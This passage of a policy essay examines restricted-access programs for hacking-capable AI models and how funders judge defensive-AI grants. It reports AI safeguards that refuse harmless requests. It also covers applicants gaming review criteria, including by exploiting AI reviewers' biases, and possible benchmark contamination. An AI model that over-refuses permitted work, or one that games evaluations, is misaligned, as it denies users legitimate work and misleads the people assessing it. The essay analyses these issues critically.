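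Since August there have been two tiers. Daybreak Blue is meant for most defenders and removes the filters that screen requests to a general model, although the model itself may still refuse. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed a set of advanced requests, such as ones about bypassing logins:

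| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, almost everything depends on getting into Red. The test measures willingness to help, so it can't show how many of the people who make such requests in practice are defenders.

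Anthropic began with much tighter restrictions. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model with unusually strong hacking skills, and withheld it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. In *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

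About 150 more organizations in over 15 countries followed in June, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of these partners' software could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Potential harm on this scale is a clearer criterion than OpenAI's, since an outsider can at least estimate how many people rely on a program, but no clinic or school will ever meet it.

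Since October, customers on paid plans have also been able to apply for access to Mythos models through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The program has three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access.

### Small and foreign defenders

The 17 companies that OpenAI named as participants in April were mostly large. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists eight banks and other financial firms, but no hospital, school or water utility. Small organizations may also find the terms frightening. OpenAI's agreement for organizations requires a customer to cover third parties' losses if anyone uses the customer's login details in breach of the rules, and the usual cap on the customer's liability doesn't apply. Stolen login details could therefore ruin a charity with one technician, whereas a bank can insure against the loss.

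Supporters of narrow access can reply that it also protects people who don't have access. If the maintainers of a web browser find and fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries without access. This is a strong argument for giving priority to widely used software. But a browser update doesn't fix a hospital's own badly configured network, which browser makers won't inspect.

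OpenAI has tried to reach such organizations through $1 billion of subsidized access, open to local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others. OpenAI's *Daybreak* says the offer lasts six months, but a hospital will still need protection after it ends.

Foreign governments have to negotiate for access. In June, The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was still discussing terms for using Mythos Preview, but Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*, citing the Financial Times, reported that ENISA and NATO had received access. In both accounts, a public agency responsible for cybersecurity across 27 countries needed a private American company's permission to use the model.

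### Permitted uses and monitoring

Both companies' schemes rely on authorization, which also proved useful in export and criminal law. OpenAI allows approved users to run penetration tests, analyze malware and look for flaws, but only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into products for customers, except through the partner program. Under a further restriction, government users may use the models to defend government systems and protected infrastructure, but not for offensive operations.

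The companies enforce these rules with account security, automated monitoring and the threat of losing access. Monitoring is easier if the company keeps records of what customers ask, but this can conflict with confidentiality. Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations whose agreements prevent the company from storing their data. Some of the most careful defenders, such as a hospital that won't let outsiders keep any patient information, might therefore have been ineligible.

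OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the company does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse. An employee of an approved firm can abuse a valid account, and a criminal can steal one, but the checks still make attacks harder.

Biology is harder to fit into this approach because nobody can authorize work on a virus the way an owner authorizes a test of a network. A developer has to rely on weaker evidence, such as the applicant's institution, its safety committee and whether the project existed before the application. OpenAI has programs called Rosalind Biodefense, which dates from May 2026, and Trusted Access for Biology Research. ForkLog reported that Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers access to Mythos 5, a later model.

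Cutting off an account is also less useful in biology than in cybersecurity, because a company can interrupt a network attack halfway through but can't take back a dangerous answer about a virus. It would be safer to approve a project than a person. For example, a team updating an influenza vaccine could get detailed answers about influenza while the model kept its usual safeguards for everything else.

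### Rejection without reasons

Honest applicants sometimes fail these checks. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained of repeated rejections even though the identity check had succeeded. Anthropic's program had approved the same person immediately. OpenAI's support staff replied that they couldn't override or explain the result, and that the program did not allow retries or appeals.

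OpenAI now allows some applicants to try again, but its support staff still can't reverse a decision or give details of the checks behind it. The company has also admitted that a technical fault caused it to remove some Blue users' access. It apologized and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of getting access back. Its terms for organizations allow it to suspend anyone at its "sole discretion."

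Developers and governments have a reason to keep some details of their checks secret, since an exact list would help criminals pass them. That doesn't justify refusing every appeal, because a reviewer can look at a case again without revealing how the checks work.

Whether a program should let rejected applicants appeal depends on what they would get access to. Suppose 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers apply, and the checks reject 5% of the defenders and 90% of the attackers. The program then rejects 495 defenders and admits 10 attackers. If everyone it rejected appeals, and reviewers admit 80% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers, the program gains 396 defenders and nine more attackers. The appeals do more good than harm as long as the average attacker does less than 44 times as much damage as the average defender prevents. That is plausible for a tier of access that mainly helps people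 review code. It is much less plausible for a tier that can produce working attacks on power grids, so strict rules about appeals make more sense for the more dangerous tiers.

Choosing who gets access also affects competition. OpenAI opens talks with prospective partners whose work is "a good fit" for its program, a criterion that could justify almost any decision. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and a small rival without access to Mythos has to compete with them using a weaker model. The AI developers had good reasons to choose partners who protect many customers, but those choices can still entrench large firms.

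### A request to pause

In December 2026 the American government tried to influence the developers' own research. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses in encryption now in use. These weaknesses were separate from November's lattice results.

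In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. They did not announce a pause, but they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on encryption.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that confidence in encryption should come from scrutiny, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. Such discoveries may not stay within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause might only leave defenders knowing less than their opponents. This is a strong argument against a long pause but a weaker one against briefly withholding a working method, which her support for careful disclosure allows.

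The NSA was also an awkward gatekeeper because it protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, and could use an unpublished weakness for either purpose. A panel that included independent cryptographers and allied governments would have less reason to keep a weakness secret for too long, but more people could leak it.

The new safeguards could also affect honest researchers. OpenAI had listed cryptographic research among the intended uses of trusted access, and cryptographers test a system by trying to break it. If the models refuse to help with these tests, the companies will need an access tier for cryptographers and will have the same difficulties deciding who qualifies.

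### What defenders have done with their access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with a weaker Claude model in an earlier version.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. By late May, reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62% were real and serious. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. That is 14% of those reported and about 2% of the estimated total.

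Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that almost none of the flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. By contrast, Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

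Anthropic has a reasonable case for withholding the details, since publishing unpatched flaws would endanger users. The low number of patches also has ordinary explanations. Many reports were recent, and some volunteers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic itself said that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, but it claimed that Mythos had a clearer advantage in finding the most sophisticated ones and turning flaws into working attacks. If that is right, restricting access to Mythos kept a dangerous skill from attackers but gave defenders less of an advantage in finding flaws than the headlines suggested.

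OpenAI's figures show a similar bottleneck. Its open-source work had identified 1,885 issues in 65 projects and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. The accepted patches amount to 24% of the issues. That share isn't comparable with Anthropic's 14%, which covers only serious flaws that Anthropic had already reported. Neither figure shows how many users installed the fixes.

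Companies fixing their own code patched flaws faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic didn't say how serious the flaws were, but the figure suggests that for many organizations the main obstacle was finding people with the time and authority to change the code, rather than getting access to the best model.

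### How long a head start lasts

Access schemes give defenders time to prepare before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic justified Project Glasswing by saying that capabilities like those of Mythos would soon spread, and in June it forecast that many other companies would have them within 6 to 12 months.

Selected defenders had exclusive access to a model of this class for a much shorter period. On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had initially considered such a model too dangerous to release. A week before the release, Anthropic had said that it had not yet developed strong enough safeguards. Fable 5 had new safeguards, which also blocked some harmless requests. Glasswing members received Mythos 5, a less restricted version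 of the same model, so defenders kept an advantage as long as the safeguards held.

Within five months, OpenAI's Astra caught up with Mythos Preview on at least one test. Mythos Preview had been the strongest performer on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had a perfect score by September 1. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, but the model also did very well on newer flaws. Attackers did not yet benefit, because OpenAI at first restricted Astra's advanced cyber skills to a small group of testers.

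Open models matter most here because anyone can use them. The operator who attacked print-management servers in August used one, which means the head start was already over for this common kind of attack, which exploits recently disclosed flaws. Finding new flaws is harder, so the attack doesn't mean that open models had caught up with Mythos.

How much a head start helps defenders depends on how quickly users install patches. Suppose fixes are available on the first day and users install half of the remaining ones every 87 days, the median patching time Moody's found for flaws known to be exploited. The table shows the share of fixes that would still be missing when attackers catch up, both at that rate and with a median of 30 days.

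| Length of head start | Fixes missing, 87-day median | Fixes missing, 30-day median |
|---|---|---|
| Nine weeks | 61% | 23% |
| Six months | 23% | 1% |
| One year | 5% | Almost none |

Cutting the median to 30 days would help as much as extending the nine-week head start to six months. It is probably also easier, because no developer controls when its rivals catch up. The real figures are likely to be worse than the table's, since volunteers may first need weeks to write a fix.

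A head start can still do lasting good, because attackers who get their model later can't exploit a flaw that everyone has patched. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches installed. That is probably a better use of the remaining lead than scanning for more flaws, which achieves little when users don't install the fixes.

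## Do different judges reach the same verdict?

Anthropic's access program immediately approved the security researcher whom OpenAI's kept rejecting. The two programs have different rules, but reviewers applying the same rules can also disagree, and then the result depends partly on who reads the application. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, as Europe's leaders were before 1914, when they mostly agreed that attackers would win a short war. A funder therefore needs to know both how often reviewers agree and how well their verdicts predict what happens.

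### How disagreement limits prediction

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) compares reviewing to taking a temperature. People can trust a thermometer if two readings a moment apart differ by 0.3 °C, but not if they differ by 3 °C, even if there is a good reason for the difference. Some disagreement is healthy, since reviewers who think alike will miss the same problems.

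The usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. It is 1 if all reviewers give an application the same score, and 0 if the score depends entirely on other things, such as who read it. Researchers commonly call 0.75 "good." If a single review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has this reliability:

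*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

When *r* is 0.2, two reviewers reach 0.33, four reach 0.5, and it takes twelve to reach 0.75.

Low reliability also limits how well reviewers' scores can predict later outcomes. If reviewers' errors are random, the correlation between scores and any outcome can't exceed the square root of the reliability. For one reviewer with a reliability of 0.2, the limit is about 0.45, where 1 is perfect prediction. Adding reviewers raises the limit but may not improve the prediction, because they can share the same mistake. For example, a hundred reviewers who all wrongly believe that schools install updates within a day will agree with one another and overrate every flaw-finding tool.

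### What happens when scientists review grants

Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. Reviewers scored the applications from 1 to 7. In the 89,284 reviews that were complete enough to analyze, a score differed from the average for its application by only 0.57 points, but a single review had a reliability of just 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. The funders typically used three to five reviewers, which raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. They would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers to reach 0.75.

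Small differences between reviewers' scores can matter a great deal when the applications score similarly. At one of the funders, the Foundation Dam, reviewers differed by the fewest points but had the lowest reliability, because the applications' scores were so close together. A fund for defensive AI that attracts mostly decent proposals is likely to have the same problem.

Finding better reviewers would probably not help much. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Hand-picked experts disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. Reviewers with greater responsibility for examining an application disagreed about 6% less.

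Reviewers seem to agree more about what to reject than about what to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund in 81–82% of cases when the application was poor, but in only 33–35% of cases when it was among the best. Some of this difference comes from the cutoff, because poor applications covered a wider range of scores and two reviewers could differ considerably while both scoring an application too low to fund. Even so, a funder should trust a panel's decision to reject a scam generator more than its choice of the best of ten security tools.

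Judges agree even less about unusual proposals. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, 55% of participants gave the ordinary version of a proposal its most common overall score, but only 30% did so for a version with a risky approach. Many proposals for defensive AI are risky in this sense, because nobody has built the tool yet.

Judges sometimes agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* found very high agreement among experts even before they met to discuss their scores. The European research program it studied almost always used three experts per proposal. The high quality of the proposals may partly explain the agreement.

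The evidence about prediction is less encouraging. According to a literature review cited by Hesselberg and colleagues, peer review predicts later research performance weakly at best. It is usually even harder to tell whether a defensive tool has prevented attacks than to assess a scientist's later work.

### The nearest evidence on AI

The most direct test would be to have many experts each label the same AI applications as offensive, defensive or dual-use. No such study is well known. Delegates at the 1932 disarmament conference did something similar with weapons, but they had national interests to protect.

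The nearest evidence is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed them in two separate pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair of researchers.

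The researchers' judgments matched 53% of the time before the discussions, hardly better than a coin toss, and 49% afterward. But when researchers reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, although the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons.

For the test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident, revised judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal in 77% of the 92 remaining pairs. These pairs were unusually clear cases, so 77% would be too optimistic for an ordinary grant round.

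The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. The others did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models. In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, could talk to each other. A co-author agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

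This is indirect evidence about defensive AI for two reasons. The researchers judged which proposal was better overall, and a proposal can be excellent research without protecting anyone. The test also treats the experts' preferences as the right answers, so when a model's choice differs from theirs, the model may be wrong or the experts may have missed something.

### Gaming the criteria

We have so far assumed that judges and applicants are honest. But an applicant who knows the criteria can write the proposal to fit them, often without making a false statement.

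An applicant's easiest trick is to relabel the tool, such as by calling an "exploit generator" "automated security validation" without changing the code. An applicant can also choose a favorable threat. A company that sells face recognition might mention finding kidnapped children but not identifying protesters. A third trick is to name a sympathetic user, such as a rural hospital, while planning to sell to anyone who can pay. A reviewer can counter these tricks by asking what the tool does, what else it could be used for, and who has bought it or will be able to buy it.

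The fourth trick is to report outputs instead of outcomes. "We found 10,000 flaws" is an output, and it may be harmful if users install few of the fixes. Another example is a safety score that rose only because the team trained a bigger model, which is why "Safetywashing" compared safety scores with general capability.

Exact measures can be gamed too. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in diesel cars it advertised as clean. The software recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, so the cars passed in the laboratory but polluted far more on the road. The developers of a deepfake detector could similarly tune it to the fakes that a funder is known to use. To prevent this, the funder can announce what it will measure but should keep the test files secret.

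AI reviewers would add new weaknesses. The models that Baig and colleagues tested gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. An applicant could exploit this by repeating the wording of the call for proposals. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so a funder who uses an AI reviewer should at least run every comparison in both orders.

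### One tool and two reviewers

Baig and colleagues studied recordings of the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. The two most common reasons were different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations (23%), and different views of how much each quality of a proposal should count (21%). Both occur in the following invented example.

A team asks for money to build an AI tool that translates old programs from C into Rust, the kind of project OpenAI suggested when it launched its cybersecurity grants. A faulty C program can read or write outside the memory set aside for it, and attackers use such errors to steal data or run their own code. Rust, a memory-safe language, prevents nearly all of these errors by refusing to build the faulty program or by stopping it before the error does damage. Translation therefore removes a large class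 of flaws without anyone having to find each one. It doesn't fix weak passwords or mistakes in a program's logic, and it protects nobody until people install the new version.

Two reviewers score the project from 0 to 10. A higher score is always better, so a 10 for capability externality means the project doesn't advance dangerous capabilities at all.

| Criterion | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
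| Protection | 9 | 5 |
| Breadth of benefit | 7 | 6 |
| Resilience | 6 | 4 |
| Capability externality | 7 | 3 |
| Average | 7.25 | 4.5 |

A judges protection over the next ten years, by which time most users will have the new versions, while B judges it over the next two, when most will still be running the old ones. They nearly agree on breadth, because the programs are free and widely used. On resilience, A expects fewer emergency repairs, while B worries that volunteers who have maintained a C program for twenty years won't be able to repair the Rust version in a crisis. On capability externality, A assumes the team will use an existing model and publish only the translated programs. B assumes the team will also train and release a stronger programming model, which would help attackers find flaws in programs that haven't been translated.

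Suppose the funder supports projects whose average across both reviewers is at least 6:

| Rule | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria count equally | 5.9 | Reject |
| Protection counts double | 6.1 | Fund |
| Capability externality counts double | 5.7 | Reject |
| Equal weights, and both reviewers consider ten years (B's protection score rises to 8) | 6.3 | Fund |
| Equal weights, and both consider two years (A's protection score falls to 5) | 5.4 | Reject |
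| Any capability score below 4 is a veto | Irrelevant | Reject |

The project is the same in every row. A funder that picks the weights after seeing the scores can get whichever decision it wants, so it should choose them beforehand. Most of the averages also differ by far less than the 2.75 points between the reviewers.

A veto stops a high protection score from making up for a serious danger, which is right when the danger is a pandemic. But it also lets one unreliable score block a project. If each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a safe project, two reviewers will block 19% of safe projects and five will block 41%. A veto would work better if it triggered a closer investigation instead of an automatic rejection.

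The investigation would be short here because the team can answer the question the reviewers disagree about. If the team agrees in the contract to use an existing model and release only translated programs, B's capability score might rise from 3 to 7. The average would then be 6.4 with equal weights, and there would be no veto. But if both reviewers considered only two years, the average would still be only 5.9, so the funder has to decide how long it is willing to wait.

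None of the four scores includes the counterfactual effect. If the programs' maintainers already plan to do the same translation next year, the grant adds only one year of protection.

### Practices that could help

A written threat model would have settled much of the argument between A and B before they scored anything. It describes who might attack, what they would attack, how they would do it and which step the tool would block. It should also include the time horizon and what the team will release. In the discussions that Baig and colleagues recorded, 28% of disagreements came from misreading a proposal, confusing text, or uncertainty about how far it answered the question. Clearer documents should reduce these disagreements. Hesselberg and colleagues also recommend clearer criteria and more structured reviews, though they expect only incremental improvements.

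Reviewers also need to use the scale in the same way. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) had 75 public health professors score descriptions of proposals. Those who first watched a short training video scored more accurately and agreed with each other more, whether they were experienced reviewers or beginners. Accuracy here meant giving the score that the scale called for, so the experiment doesn't show that training helps anyone predict which projects will succeed. Training is still worth doing because it takes so little time.

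Deep funding divides money between software projects using pairwise comparison, which doesn't need a shared scale. This method works best when the projects clearly differ. For proposals that answered different questions, agreement in the *TASTE* study was 79% when a researcher's scores were at least two points apart and 64% when they were at least one point apart. This supports asking reviewers which of two projects is better and how sure they are. It doesn't prove that comparing is more reliable than scoring, because Baig and colleagues derived these preferences from scores.

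In an independent adversarial review, a funder pays somebody outside the project to look for ways to misuse or defeat it, much as SecureBio is paying consultants to find gaps in its disease detection. There is little evidence that this improves grant decisions, but there is a good reason to get the criticism in writing before the panel meets. According to the Marie Curie study, earlier research on larger panels found that discussion reduced members' disagreement without making the final score more reliable. Panel members may be persuading each other without getting any closer to what another panel would decide.

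Funders should also fix their indicators in advance, because someone who chooses the measure afterward can make almost any result look like success. Hesselberg and colleagues did this in their own research, registering 15 predictions before they analyzed the data. The results supported only four. If they hadn't recorded their prediction that experts would agree more, they could easily have explained the opposite result as what everyone should have expected. For the translation tool, the funder could specify the share of translated programs that maintainers adopt within a year, the share of users who install them, and how often the programs crash.

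Staged funding lets a funder act on those indicators before spending all the money. Suppose ten projects would cost $1 million each, and each has a 40% chance of working. If a $100,000 pilot reliably showed which ones work, the funder would spend $1 million on pilots and about $3.6 million on finishing the four good projects, instead of $10 million on all ten. Real pilots will sometimes give wrong results, so the saving would be smaller. Staged funding also doesn't stop a team from publishing a dangerous method during the pilot, so the funder has to assess capability externalities before the first payment.
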